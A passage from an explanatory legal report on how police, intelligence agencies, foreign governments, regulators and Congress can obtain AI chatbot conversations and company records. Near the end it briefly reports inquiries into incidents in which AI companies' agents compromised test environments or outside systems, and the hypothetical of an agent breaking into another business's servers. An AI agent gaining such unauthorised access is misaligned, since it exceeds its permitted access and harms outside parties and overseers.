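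The case for protecting the text of a conversation looks stronger than the case against it. It would be odd if the police needed a warrant to learn that someone had visited a psychiatrist's office but not to read what he told a chatbot about his depression. The case for protection is weaker for payment records and other account data, which closely resemble the bank records in Miller.

Lower courts have begun to apply *Chatrie* to other technologies, though the first rulings still concern location. In *United States v. Kyle*, a federal judge in Oklahoma relied on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* in ruling that a deputy needed a warrant to look up more than 50 licence-plate camera records of one car over about 30 days, according to Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search*.

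### Reverse prompt warrants

Police use a reverse warrant when they have a piece of evidence but no suspect, unlike an ordinary warrant, which targets a known suspect. They use a geofence warrant to find out who was in a certain place at a certain time. With a keyword warrant, they ask a search engine company who looked up a certain term, and with a reverse prompt warrant, they ask an AI company who typed a certain prompt.

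All three can identify innocent people. After an arson, the police might ask Google for everyone who had searched for the address of the building. The list could include the arsonist, but Pfefferkorn points out that it could also include party guests, a taxi driver and somebody delivering pizza. A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot how to make a fire look accidental could similarly identify crime novelists and insurance investigators.

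Prompts can nevertheless be much more distinctive than searches. The Homeland Security warrant of 2025 identified one account by the Sherlock Holmes prompt and ChatGPT's answers. The Perkins Coie panel thought judges might find that demands this precise meet the Fourth Amendment's particularity requirement, unlike a keyword warrant for common search terms. A warrant that described a topic instead of an exact text would be much broader than a typical keyword warrant. People can ask the same thing in thousands of ways, and someone at the company would have to decide which conversations matched.

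Courts disagree about existing kinds of reverse warrant:

- In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a modern "general warrant", the kind of open-ended search authority that the Fourth Amendment was written to ban.
- In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's supreme court held that people have a privacy interest in their Google search history. It relied on the state's constitution, so federal courts need not follow it. It also held that judges must examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude", because searching for information is bound up with free expression.
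- Kurtz went the other way on privacy. If users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their searches, the police don't need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, and the question of how precise it must be never arises.

The free-expression argument in Seymour may matter more for chatbots than for search engines. Suarez and Mieczkowski suggest that the First Amendment could be as strong a ground as the Fourth for challenging a demand for chats, because a prompt expresses much more than a keyword.

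A defendant can prove that a search was unconstitutional and still be convicted with the evidence it produced. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers reasonably relied on it. The trial judge in Chatrie found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the location data anyway. The courts in Smith and Seymour also admitted evidence under the exception. It will be harder to invoke once appeals courts have clearly ruled on a type of warrant, but they have not done so for warrants seeking prompts.

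#### How many people would a warrant return?

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in a million of them typed a prompt that matches the warrant. The company would return 1,200 people. If exactly one of them committed the crime and the police know nothing else, the chance that any particular person on the list is guilty is 1 in 1,200. The same calculation for shorter lists, including those in Chatrie, shows how much the length matters:

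| People on the list | Chance that any one of them is the culprit |
|---|---|
| 1,200 (illustrative prompt warrant) | 0.08% |
| 19 (phones first found in Chatrie) | 5% |
| 3 (people named in Chatrie) | 33% |

These figures are generous because they assume that the culprit is on the list, and he may have used a different chatbot or none. A 0.08% chance is not a fair probability on any reasonable reading, so the matching prompt alone could not justify searching the homes or full chat histories of all 1,200 people.

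In Chatrie, the government argued that the police needed only probable cause to believe that Google had information that would help solve the crime. On this view, the judge considers the company's database, and it doesn't matter that most people in the results are innocent. The argument has some support in the Supreme Court's summary of probable cause, under which the test is whether evidence is likely to be in the place searched. But the government's approach would make probable cause easiest to show against the largest databases, because the more people a company keeps records on, the more likely it is that the culprit is among them. Only the particularity requirement would then limit the search.

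A warrant could reduce the problem by proceeding in stages, each approved by a judge. The company might first report only the rough location of each of the 1,200 matching users, without names. If two of them lived in the town where the crime happened, and the police had good reason to think the culprit was local, the chance that each was the culprit would rise to about 50%. A judge could then approve the release of those two names. In Chatrie, Jackson objected that officers had made this kind of choice themselves.

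Dividing the process into stages would not satisfy everyone, because the company must first search the logs of all 1.2 billion users to find the 1,200. Gorsuch considered the equivalent step in Chatrie a search in its own right, because the government had forced Google to look through users' data on its behalf. NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association, whose legal centre litigated Chatrie, also stresses that the warrant directed Google to search the records of hundreds of millions of people.

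#### Pfefferkorn's questions

When Pfefferkorn wrote about the Homeland Security warrant in October 2025, she set out questions that courts and OpenAI would have to answer. Besides asking about secrecy orders, she wanted to know:

- whether judges will approve reverse prompt warrants as readily as many of them approved keyword and geofence warrants, and whether prosecutors will shop around for a willing judge
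- how well OpenAI can search all its users' chats for a particular phrase, and how far back
- how OpenAI will apply its rule that a request must "unambiguously identify" an account when a prompt matches several
- whether it will fight warrants that target prompts about protests, abortion, gender-affirming care or immigration status
- whether chief executive Sam Altman's ties to the Trump administration will affect how the company responds
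- whether OpenAI could redesign its systems so that it is unable to comply.

In March 2026 Pfefferkorn gave a partial answer about what OpenAI is able to do. If OpenAI could find one account from a prompt and its response, it can presumably produce a list of several. OpenAI's identification rule would give it grounds to refuse, but the rule is company policy, which OpenAI can change and a court may override.

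Google's experience explains her concern. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber also received them, but Google was the only company known to respond. Its staff sometimes limited the data police received. In Chatrie, officers initially asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. In July 2025, Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

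An AI company would find that solution harder to copy. It could store finished conversations on the user's device, but each prompt would still have to reach the company's servers for the model to answer it. The company would also lose the logs it uses to detect misuse.

### Privilege and United States v. Heppner

The Fourth Amendment governs how the government obtains a conversation. Privilege separately keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence, even when the police have a valid warrant. For example, the police usually need a warrant to get someone's email to a friend from the email provider, but once they have the email, prosecutors can use it in court. An email asking a lawyer for advice is normally protected from both seizure and use in court.

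In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive facing fraud charges tried to keep his conversations with Claude from prosecutors. He claimed attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan rejected both claims.

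Rakoff reasoned that no attorney-client relationship exists "or could exist" between a user and a platform such as Claude, TechRadar reports in *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, he also accepted that a chatbot does not give legal advice and that its users can't reasonably expect confidentiality. Digital Trends notes that the executive's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. That counted against work-product protection in particular, which exists largely to shield a lawyer's case preparation. A client whose lawyer had directed the research would have a better argument.

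Another federal court reached a different result on work product in the same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, a magistrate judge refused to make a woman representing herself hand over records of her use of AI tools. He treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so using it did not amount to giving her preparations to the other side. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because Warner had no lawyer, and the rules for civil cases protect material that a party prepares for herself. Neither ruling binds other courts.

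In a later case, in June 2026, a Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a securities-fraud defendant named Kim. Kim said he had used AI tools for "case-related research" and that the search would expose his defence strategy. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, the judge did not rule on whether the chats were privileged and left Kim free to raise the claim later about specific items.

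Clients may also lose a privilege they already have. If a client pastes a lawyer's confidential letter into a chatbot for a plain-English version, prosecutors may argue that he gave up the privilege by disclosing the letter to an outsider. The defence firm Sher Tremonte has added a warning about this to its client contracts, according to Futurism's *Mum's The Word*.

The test for privilege differs from the Fourth Amendment test for privacy. Prosecutors may still cite Heppner in Fourth Amendment cases, because a finding that chats are not confidential sounds like a finding that they are not private. Judges interpret privilege narrowly because it deprives courts of relevant evidence, and sharing the information with an outsider usually destroys the privilege. Under Chatrie, information can remain private for Fourth Amendment purposes even though a company stores and uses it.

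### Proposals for an AI privilege

Altman has argued that sensitive conversations with AI should eventually receive protection similar to that given to conversations with doctors and lawyers, according to Digital Trends. People already ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and criminal charges, and some can't afford a professional. People who fear that their questions will end up in court may not ask them, just as clients who distrust their lawyers may hide facts.

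Such a privilege would protect users where a warrant requirement does not. In the Missouri vandalism case, the police read the suspect's ChatGPT question on his own phone, with his consent. A privilege could have kept the question out of court, because it would cover the conversation wherever the police found it. The privilege could also apply in civil lawsuits.

A serious weakness in the comparison with doctors and lawyers is that they owe their clients duties of confidentiality and can lose their licences for breaching them, while chatbots are not licensed. A legislature could impose similar duties on AI companies, but the companies would have to make large changes to how they work. For example, a lawyer would be in serious trouble for letting outside reviewers read client files or for using the files to develop a product for other customers.

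The scope of the privilege would also be hard to define. A single conversation may cover a rash, a recipe and a plan to defraud an insurer. Protecting all of it would hide evidence of crimes, and protecting only the sensitive parts would require somebody to read the whole conversation to identify them. Attorney-client privilege already excludes communications made to further a crime or fraud, and an AI privilege would presumably need the same exception.

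OpenAI has its own interest in the proposal, since a broad privilege could help it withhold chat logs that people suing the company may need to prove their case. Giving the privilege only to the user, who could waive it, would reduce this risk, but it would not help a plaintiff who needs other people's chats.

Some companies favour a technical solution over a legal one. Eamonn Maguire of Proton told TechRadar that the only real protection is a provider that never holds conversations in readable form. Proton sells a privacy-focused AI assistant, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. A provider without readable conversations would have little to give the police, whatever courts decide about privilege, but it would find misuse harder to detect.

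## Intelligence demands and demands from foreign governments

Criminal search warrants often become public eventually, because prosecutors want to use the evidence in court. Intelligence agencies rarely need to use evidence in court, and the laws they work under can keep a demand secret for years. Foreign governments may be unable to compel the company holding the chats to hand them over.

### National security letters

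A national security letter is a demand for customer records that the FBI sends without asking a judge. Under the U.S. Code, the FBI director can sign one or delegate the job to an official ranked deputy assistant director or higher at headquarters, or to the special agent in charge of a field office. The signer certifies that the records are needed for an authorised investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. According to the legal database PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, an investigation of an American can't rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects.

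The letters cover a customer's name, address, length of service and "local and long distance toll billing records". The Justice Department's *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, a legal opinion for the FBI, treats that list as complete. An ordinary subpoena can obtain more, including internet addresses and card numbers. The opinion describes toll records as records that could be used to charge for incoming or outgoing calls. Chatbots don't handle calls, so a letter to an AI company would probably produce little more than a name, an address and the age of the account.

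The letters may also not apply to chatbots at all. The statute covers providers of a "wire or electronic communication service" and does not mention remote computing services. If courts decided that a chatbot company provided only remote computing services, the company would have a decent argument for refusing.

The FBI can forbid the company to reveal the letter by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security or a person's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may still tell its lawyer and the staff it needs to comply. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3511, it can ask a federal court to cancel or narrow the demand if compliance would be unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. To contest the secrecy, the company can simply notify the government that it wants a judge to review the ban, and the government then has 30 days to apply for a court order keeping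 it in place. The judge must grant the order if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms, which makes the review hard for the company to win.

### Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires a separate court order for each person the government wants to monitor. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews these applications in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

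Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes the need for an individual court order when the target is a foreigner abroad. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification with their procedures for choosing targets, handling what they collect and searching it later. If the court approves the procedures, the government can issue orders, called directives, that require companies to help for up to a year, and its analysts choose the targets. Agencies use directives to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026).

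Suppose an intelligence analyst thinks a chemist abroad is discussing a weapons programme with a chatbot. A detective would need a warrant naming the account to get the chats, but the analyst needs only a foreign-intelligence purpose, which need not involve a crime, and a reasonable belief that the chemist is a foreigner outside the United States.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* and the section after it, the government may not target Americans anywhere, or anybody known to be in the United States. It also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for watching a particular person in the country, or intentionally collect a message when it knows that the sender and all the recipients are there. Since 2024 the law has also banned, without exceptions, collecting messages that merely mention a target.

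Americans' messages are collected anyway, because Americans write to foreigners. This "incidental collection" will probably work differently with chatbots, since the user is writing to a machine. An American's words would mostly enter a foreigner's chat log when the foreigner pastes in an email thread, uploads a contract or shares a workspace with American colleagues.

Once the material is in the government's database, officials can search it for an American's name without a warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), FBI staff generally need approval from a supervisor or lawyer first, and from the deputy director if the name belongs to a politician or journalist. With limited exceptions, they may not search for an American's name solely to investigate a crime.

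FBI director Kash Patel has told Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's searches comply with the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article by critics of the programme, disputes the figure. It cites press reports of an unpublished ruling in which the court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. Outsiders can't check these reports while the ruling stays secret, but if the reports are right, the compliance rate leaves out the searches most likely to break the rules.

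### Does Section 702 cover AI companies?

The government can send directives only to an "electronic communication service provider", a term that includes any company that provides an electronic communication service (ECS) or a remote computing service (RCS) under the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn and others place chatbot companies in those categories in order to require police to get a warrant, but the same classification would also expose foreign users to surveillance without one.

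Congress widened the definition in April 2024. It now includes "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, unless the provider is primarily a place such as a hotel, home or restaurant. Read literally, the new category covers OpenAI and Anthropic even if they are neither an ECS nor an RCS, because they provide a service and have access to servers that store prompts.

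There is some reason to read the new definition more narrowly than its wording suggests. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), published in the Congressional Record, calls the change a "technical modification". Congress was responding to secret-court rulings that had put one company's service outside the old definition, and the Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for that type of provider. But the promise is a policy that a later attorney general could drop, and the type of provider is officially secret. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law, warns that the text would let the National Security Agency (NSA) compel almost any American business to help.

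AI companies are probably covered even without the new category. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the appeals court for FISA cases noted in the same litigation that judges had already extended the ECS label from telephone and email companies to web hosts and social networks. The court also held that the test applies to each service separately, as quoted in emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023). A company could therefore be covered for its chatbot but not for a model that customers run on their own machines.

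### The law's expiry in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress postponed the date but could not agree on a renewal. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to extend the law to April 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone. Another extension failed in the House on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day.

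Surveillance under FISA Section 702 continued after the section's repeal because a transition clause keeps existing court orders and directives valid until they expire. The secret court that oversees it had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can run until 17 March 2027. Companies can still challenge a directive in that court, and the court can still hold them in contempt if they disobey one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center notes that Yahoo lost in court when it refused to obey a directive after an earlier law lapsed in 2008.

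An AI company that had no directive before June might have a better argument than Yahoo did. The clause preserves directives the government had already issued. It is less clear whether officials can use the surviving certifications to issue a directive to a new company, and any dispute about it would probably be secret.

The administration wants a renewal before Democrats take control of Congress in January, because the new majority would probably demand stronger warrant requirements for searches about Americans. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director asked for one in a joint letter. Some senior Democrats agree. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Ron Wyden, a Democratic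 senator who has held up earlier renewals, opposes a renewal without major reforms.

The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, has weakened the case for urgency by testifying that the lapse caused no substantial fall in collection, though he fears that companies will start refusing to comply. Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, thinks a renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. On 3 December, Senate leaders began work on a package that could carry it, made up of government funding and possibly the annual defence bill. Its text was still being negotiated, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). If nothing passes by 17 March, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target.

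### What companies may reveal about secret demands

A company that receives national security demands may not publish exact numbers. Federal law (50 U.S.C. § 1874) gives it a choice of four formats:

| Width of the range | What the company can report separately | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (starting at 0–999) | National security letters, FISA demands for content, FISA demands for non-content data | Every six months |
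| 500 (starting at 0–499) | Broadly the same categories, in less detail | Every six months |
| 250 (starting at 0–249) | Nothing; one combined total | Every six months |
| 100 (starting at 0–99) | Nothing; one combined total | Once a year, after a one-year delay |

Anthropic uses the narrowest range, and for 2024 it reported 0–99 letters, orders and directives, targeting 0–99 accounts. These figures don't show whether Anthropic received any, and they don't distinguish a letter asking for a name from a directive for years of chats. Because of the reporting delay, figures for 2025 cannot appear before the end of 2026.

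The statutes probably allow the government to collect foreigners' chats from AI companies, but the public record doesn't show that it has done so. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 named Google and Microsoft among the companies supplying data to the agency. Both companies now run chatbots, but the documents are much older than those products and don't show what happens to the chatbots' logs.

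### The CLOUD Act

In 2013, American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers covered by the Stored Communications Act to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

An American warrant can reach a European customer's files in Frankfurt if the American company storing them can retrieve them. Corporate structure may matter more than where the data is stored. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through OpenAI Ireland, which operates under Irish law. An American court would have to decide whether the US company controls the Irish company's records. If it does, complying with a warrant could put OpenAI in breach of European data protection law, which restricts transfers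 based solely on a foreign court's order.

The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to make agreements that let each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's companies. Agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia are in force. The European Union was still negotiating one in June 2026 (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*). Without an agreement, the Stored Communications Act generally bars an American provider from giving content to a foreign government, so that government has to ask the American government for help.

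### A French prosecutor wants a user's chats

Suppose a prosecutor in Lyon suspects a local man of using a chatbot to plan a fraud. The American company that runs the chatbot stores his chats in the United States and has appointed a legal representative in Dublin.

If the prosecutor uses the treaty, the request goes through the French justice ministry to the US Justice Department. American lawyers turn it into a warrant application, and an American judge decides whether the facts amount to probable cause. The company then gives the chats to the American authorities, who send them to France. Such requests typically take 6 to 18 months, according to the legal directory Global Law Experts. The suspect could delete his chats long before then. Even if the company preserved them on OpenAI's usual terms, the copy could expire after about six months.

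Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has given French prosecutors a faster option, the European Production Order, which goes directly to the company's representative. The regulation applies in every member state except Denmark. A French prosecutor can sign an order for subscriber data without a judge, but a judge must issue or validate an order for chats. Such an order must be necessary and proportionate, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Fraud meets that threshold in France, where the maximum is five years.

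| | Treaty request | European Production Order |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The US government | The company's representative in the EU |
| Who approves access to chats | An American judge | A French judge |
| Main test | Probable cause under American law | Necessity, proportionality and a serious enough offence |
| Time | Typically 6–18 months | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |

The eight-hour deadline applies to imminent threats to someone's life or safety, including threats from an attack on critical infrastructure. An authority can also order a company to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* explains that the Regulation doesn't require companies to retain data in advance or to decrypt it. A company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

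#### Grounds for refusal

The company can object that an order is incomplete, contains an obvious error, covers data the company doesn't have, or would make it break another country's law. It is poorly placed to raise many other objections because it receives a standard certificate instead of the order itself, and Salgado and colleagues warn that the certificate may not reveal defects in the underlying case.

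A second authority, in the country where the company has its representative, can refuse an order that conflicts with legal privilege or press freedom, or that would cause a "manifest breach" of fundamental rights. For traffic data and content, the issuing state must normally notify this authority, which then has ten days to object. In an emergency, the company discloses the data first, and the authority has 96 hours to object to its use.

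This safeguard would do little for the Lyon suspect. The Regulation waives notification when the issuing authority reasonably believes that the offence took place in its own country and the person whose data it wants lives there. Irish officials would probably see the order only if the company refused and France asked them to enforce it. The French judge would be the main check. The suspect could seek a remedy in a French court once he knew about the order, but French law may allow the authorities to delay telling him.

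#### The conflict with American law

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the company has a serious objection, because complying with the French order could mean breaking American law. If the French authorities insisted, a French court would weigh the two countries' interests, including each one's connection to the case. The suspect and the crime are both in France, so the court might well uphold the order and leave the company to choose which law to break. An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove the conflict, and a ruling that the Act does not cover chatbots would also remove it.

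A company like OpenAI, whose Irish subsidiary serves French users, might avoid some of this if the subsidiary controls the chats. OpenAI's policy, which took effect in January, still directs most non-Irish requests to government channels such as mutual legal assistance, but it allows OpenAI Ireland to answer foreign legal process directly "in some cases".

The EU Regulation also leaves unclear which chatbots it covers. It applies to online services that store or process users' data only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. A chatbot that keeps years of searchable conversations and files seems to qualify, but one that deletes everything after each session might not.

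Many governments were not ready either. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Commission began infringement proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported full adoption of the companion directive on company representatives. It is unknown how often authorities have used the new orders against AI companies. OpenAI's published counts stop in June 2026, before the Regulation applied.

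### The United Kingdom

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies to "telecommunications operators", including foreign ones with users in the country. The definition includes services that help people create, manage or store communications over a network, so it plausibly covers chatbots, although this is untested. To obtain content, the authorities need a warrant that a minister normally issues and an independent judicial commissioner approves. They need only a lesser authorisation for non-content data. The government can order an operator to retain non-content data for up to 12 months.

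The Act matters most for companies that want to make their users' chats unreadable even to themselves. The government can use a technical capability notice to require an operator to maintain the ability to supply data, which may include removing encryption the operator has applied. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received one, and Apple then withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. No similar notice to an AI company is publicly known.

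In ordinary criminal cases, Britain's agreement with the United States lets British authorities send orders directly to American providers. It does not let them target Americans or people in the United States. British users of OpenAI appear to be customers of its US company, since under its policy its Irish company serves only the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

### Chinese chatbot providers

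China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep what they learn secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies seek data for national security or a criminal investigation. It forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. DeepSeek could therefore be legally required to refuse a French prosecutor's request for a suspect's chats.

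DeepSeek's privacy policy says it stores users' personal data in China, which makes foreigners' chats easy to obtain under these laws. Lawyers disagree about how much the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits the intelligence duty. The Data Security Law requires officials to follow "strict approval procedures", but China has no equivalent of the American system's independent judicial review, and Chinese companies publish no counts of the demands they receive. There is no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese chatbot company giving a foreign user's chats to the intelligence services, but given the secrecy rules, this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

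The risk depends on who runs the model. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and when an American or European company runs one on its own servers, the chats go to that company instead of DeepSeek. A government that wanted the chats would then have to demand them from that company, under the laws that apply to it.

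## Demands by regulators, legislatures and civil courts

Regulators, legislators and private litigants can demand an AI company's records without suspecting any user of a crime. They more often want to know what the company itself did, whereas police and intelligence agencies usually want the records of a particular person. In the United States, the main official demands of this kind come from Congress, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

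| Demand | What triggers it | How a company contests it |
|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | An investigation of a possible violation | Petition to the FTC, normally within 20 days. If that fails, the company can refuse and defend itself when the FTC asks a court to enforce the demand |
| FTC Section 6(b) order | A decision by the commissioners to study a subject | The same route |
| State attorney general's civil investigative demand | A possible violation of state law, usually consumer protection law | Usually a petition to a state court |
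| Congressional subpoena | An inquiry into a subject on which Congress could legislate | Negotiation with the committee, or refusal and a defence against contempt proceedings |

The FTC uses civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for documents, written answers or testimony, to decide whether to sue. Courts generally enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is relevant, a test the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The test is easy to meet, so companies mostly negotiate with the agency's staff over how much they must produce.

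### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand detailed answers for studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, as National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026) explains. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The seven included OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Each had 45 days to file a sworn report, mostly covering the period since January 2022.

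Most of the questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) concern the companies' own conduct. The agency asked for monthly user numbers by age group, pre-launch test results, and the safety measures each company had considered and rejected, with its reasons. It also asked for documents about concerns that employees and contractors had raised internally. A regulator can therefore discover a recorded warning even if the person who raised it never went to the government.

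The FTC's demands covered some user content. It demanded a representative sample of chatbot outputs on subjects such as the product's risks, and defined "output" to include full or partial transcripts. It also demanded de-identified complaints on a long list of topics, and a parent's complaint may well quote the child's chat. For prompts that broke a company's rules, it asked for the date, the user's age group and the company's response, but not the text of the prompts.

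In a notice at the end of the order, the FTC says it is not seeking anything that federal communications privacy law, including the Stored Communications Act, forbids a company to disclose. It then tells companies covered by that law not to divulge customers' communications "other than the content, records, and information specifically requested". A company that wanted to withhold transcripts could cite the first statement, and the FTC could reply that it had specifically requested them.

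The agency can also get chats from the people and businesses that use chatbots. In October 2026 it sent 6(b) orders about personalised pricing to nine companies, including airlines and food-delivery platforms. Those orders define "document" to include content in ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). If an airline's analyst used Claude to design a pricing rule, the airline may have to produce the conversation. The Stored Communications Act restricts service providers, so it would not normally help a customer refuse.

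According to National Law Review, 6(b) orders typically lead to reports, which lead to investigations and litigation. A company answering an order therefore has to assume that a government lawyer may later use its answers against it.

### The 2026 inquiry into AI companies

On 30 September 2026 the FTC disclosed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI models and had examined safety incidents at both companies. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency had begun the investigation earlier in the year. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026).

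The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic warned in its stock-market listing papers that the investigation could bring substantial costs and force it to redesign its models. By early November the FTC had taken no legal action against either company.

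The request for marketing materials reflects the FTC's lack of general authority over the safety of AI models. The agency can act if a company misled consumers, for instance by advertising a safeguard that its staff knew was unreliable. It can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that honestly describes a dangerous model might therefore avoid a deception charge but still face an unfairness charge. If an agent broke into another business's servers during a test, the FTC would have to connect the break-in to consumer harm or to something the company had told consumers.

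A civil investigative demand is a poor way for the FTC to obtain a named user's chats, because OpenAI requires a warrant before it discloses content and the FTC, as a civil agency, cannot apply for a criminal search warrant. The FTC can, however, ask users who complain to supply their own conversations.

Including METR in the inquiry could discourage AI companies from letting outsiders examine their failures. An evaluator's notes may be more candid than the company's report, and so more valuable to an investigator. A company that expects the FTC to obtain those notes may give the next evaluator less access, or insist that the work go through its lawyers.

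### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can usually send civil investigative demands under their state's consumer protection law. In Texas, for example, a company can ask a state court to modify or set aside a demand within 20 days or before its response is due, whichever comes first. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general sent demands to Meta and Character.AI over claims that their chatbots could serve as mental health tools. The Stored Communications Act also applies to state agencies, so requests for user content raise the same difficulty as in an FTC inquiry.

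An attorney general who sues an AI company gains another way to obtain chats. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October 2026. Their complaint accuses the company of misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. The states can now use discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must give the other relevant evidence. If they request large numbers of chats, the court can look to the copyright litigation against OpenAI, where judges have already approved such a request.

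### Congress and the Hugging Face breach

Congressional inquiries into the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began with letters. House members asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August, and it provided some of them a week late, according to *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He asked about every incident since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

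A company has no legal duty to answer a congressional committee's letter, but it does have a duty to answer a subpoena. Enforcing a subpoena is slow. The committee must persuade its full chamber to hold the company in contempt, and then either ask the Justice Department to prosecute, which it may decline to do, or seek a court order. A company generally can't sue Congress to block a subpoena in advance, so to challenge one it has to refuse to comply and risk contempt. The Stored Communications Act also gives a company a good reason to withhold users' chats from a committee, because the Act's exceptions for disclosing content do not include congressional subpoenas.

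Subpoenas are likely to become more common when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's planned oversight includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents. On election night, Democratic senator Ed Markey predicted a large number of subpoenas.

### Records of the company's own agents

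Hawley and the House members wanted agent logs, which record the commands a company's AI agents ran, the messages they exchanged and the systems they reached during internal tests. They did not need to know what any customer had typed into ChatGPT. Safety regulators may need agent logs more than user logs, which show how people use a finished product, because agent logs can show how a model behaves before release.

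These records also raise fewer privacy problems. An internal test normally has no customer whose privacy a warrant would protect, and OpenAI could not plausibly describe its own experiment as a customer's communications. It would have stronger objections based on trade secrets and security, since the logs may contain working methods of attack. A regulator could address those concerns by reading the logs on the company's premises or keeping them confidential. The distinction between company and customer records is harder to apply when an agent works for a customer, because its log contains both the customer's instructions and the agent's own actions.

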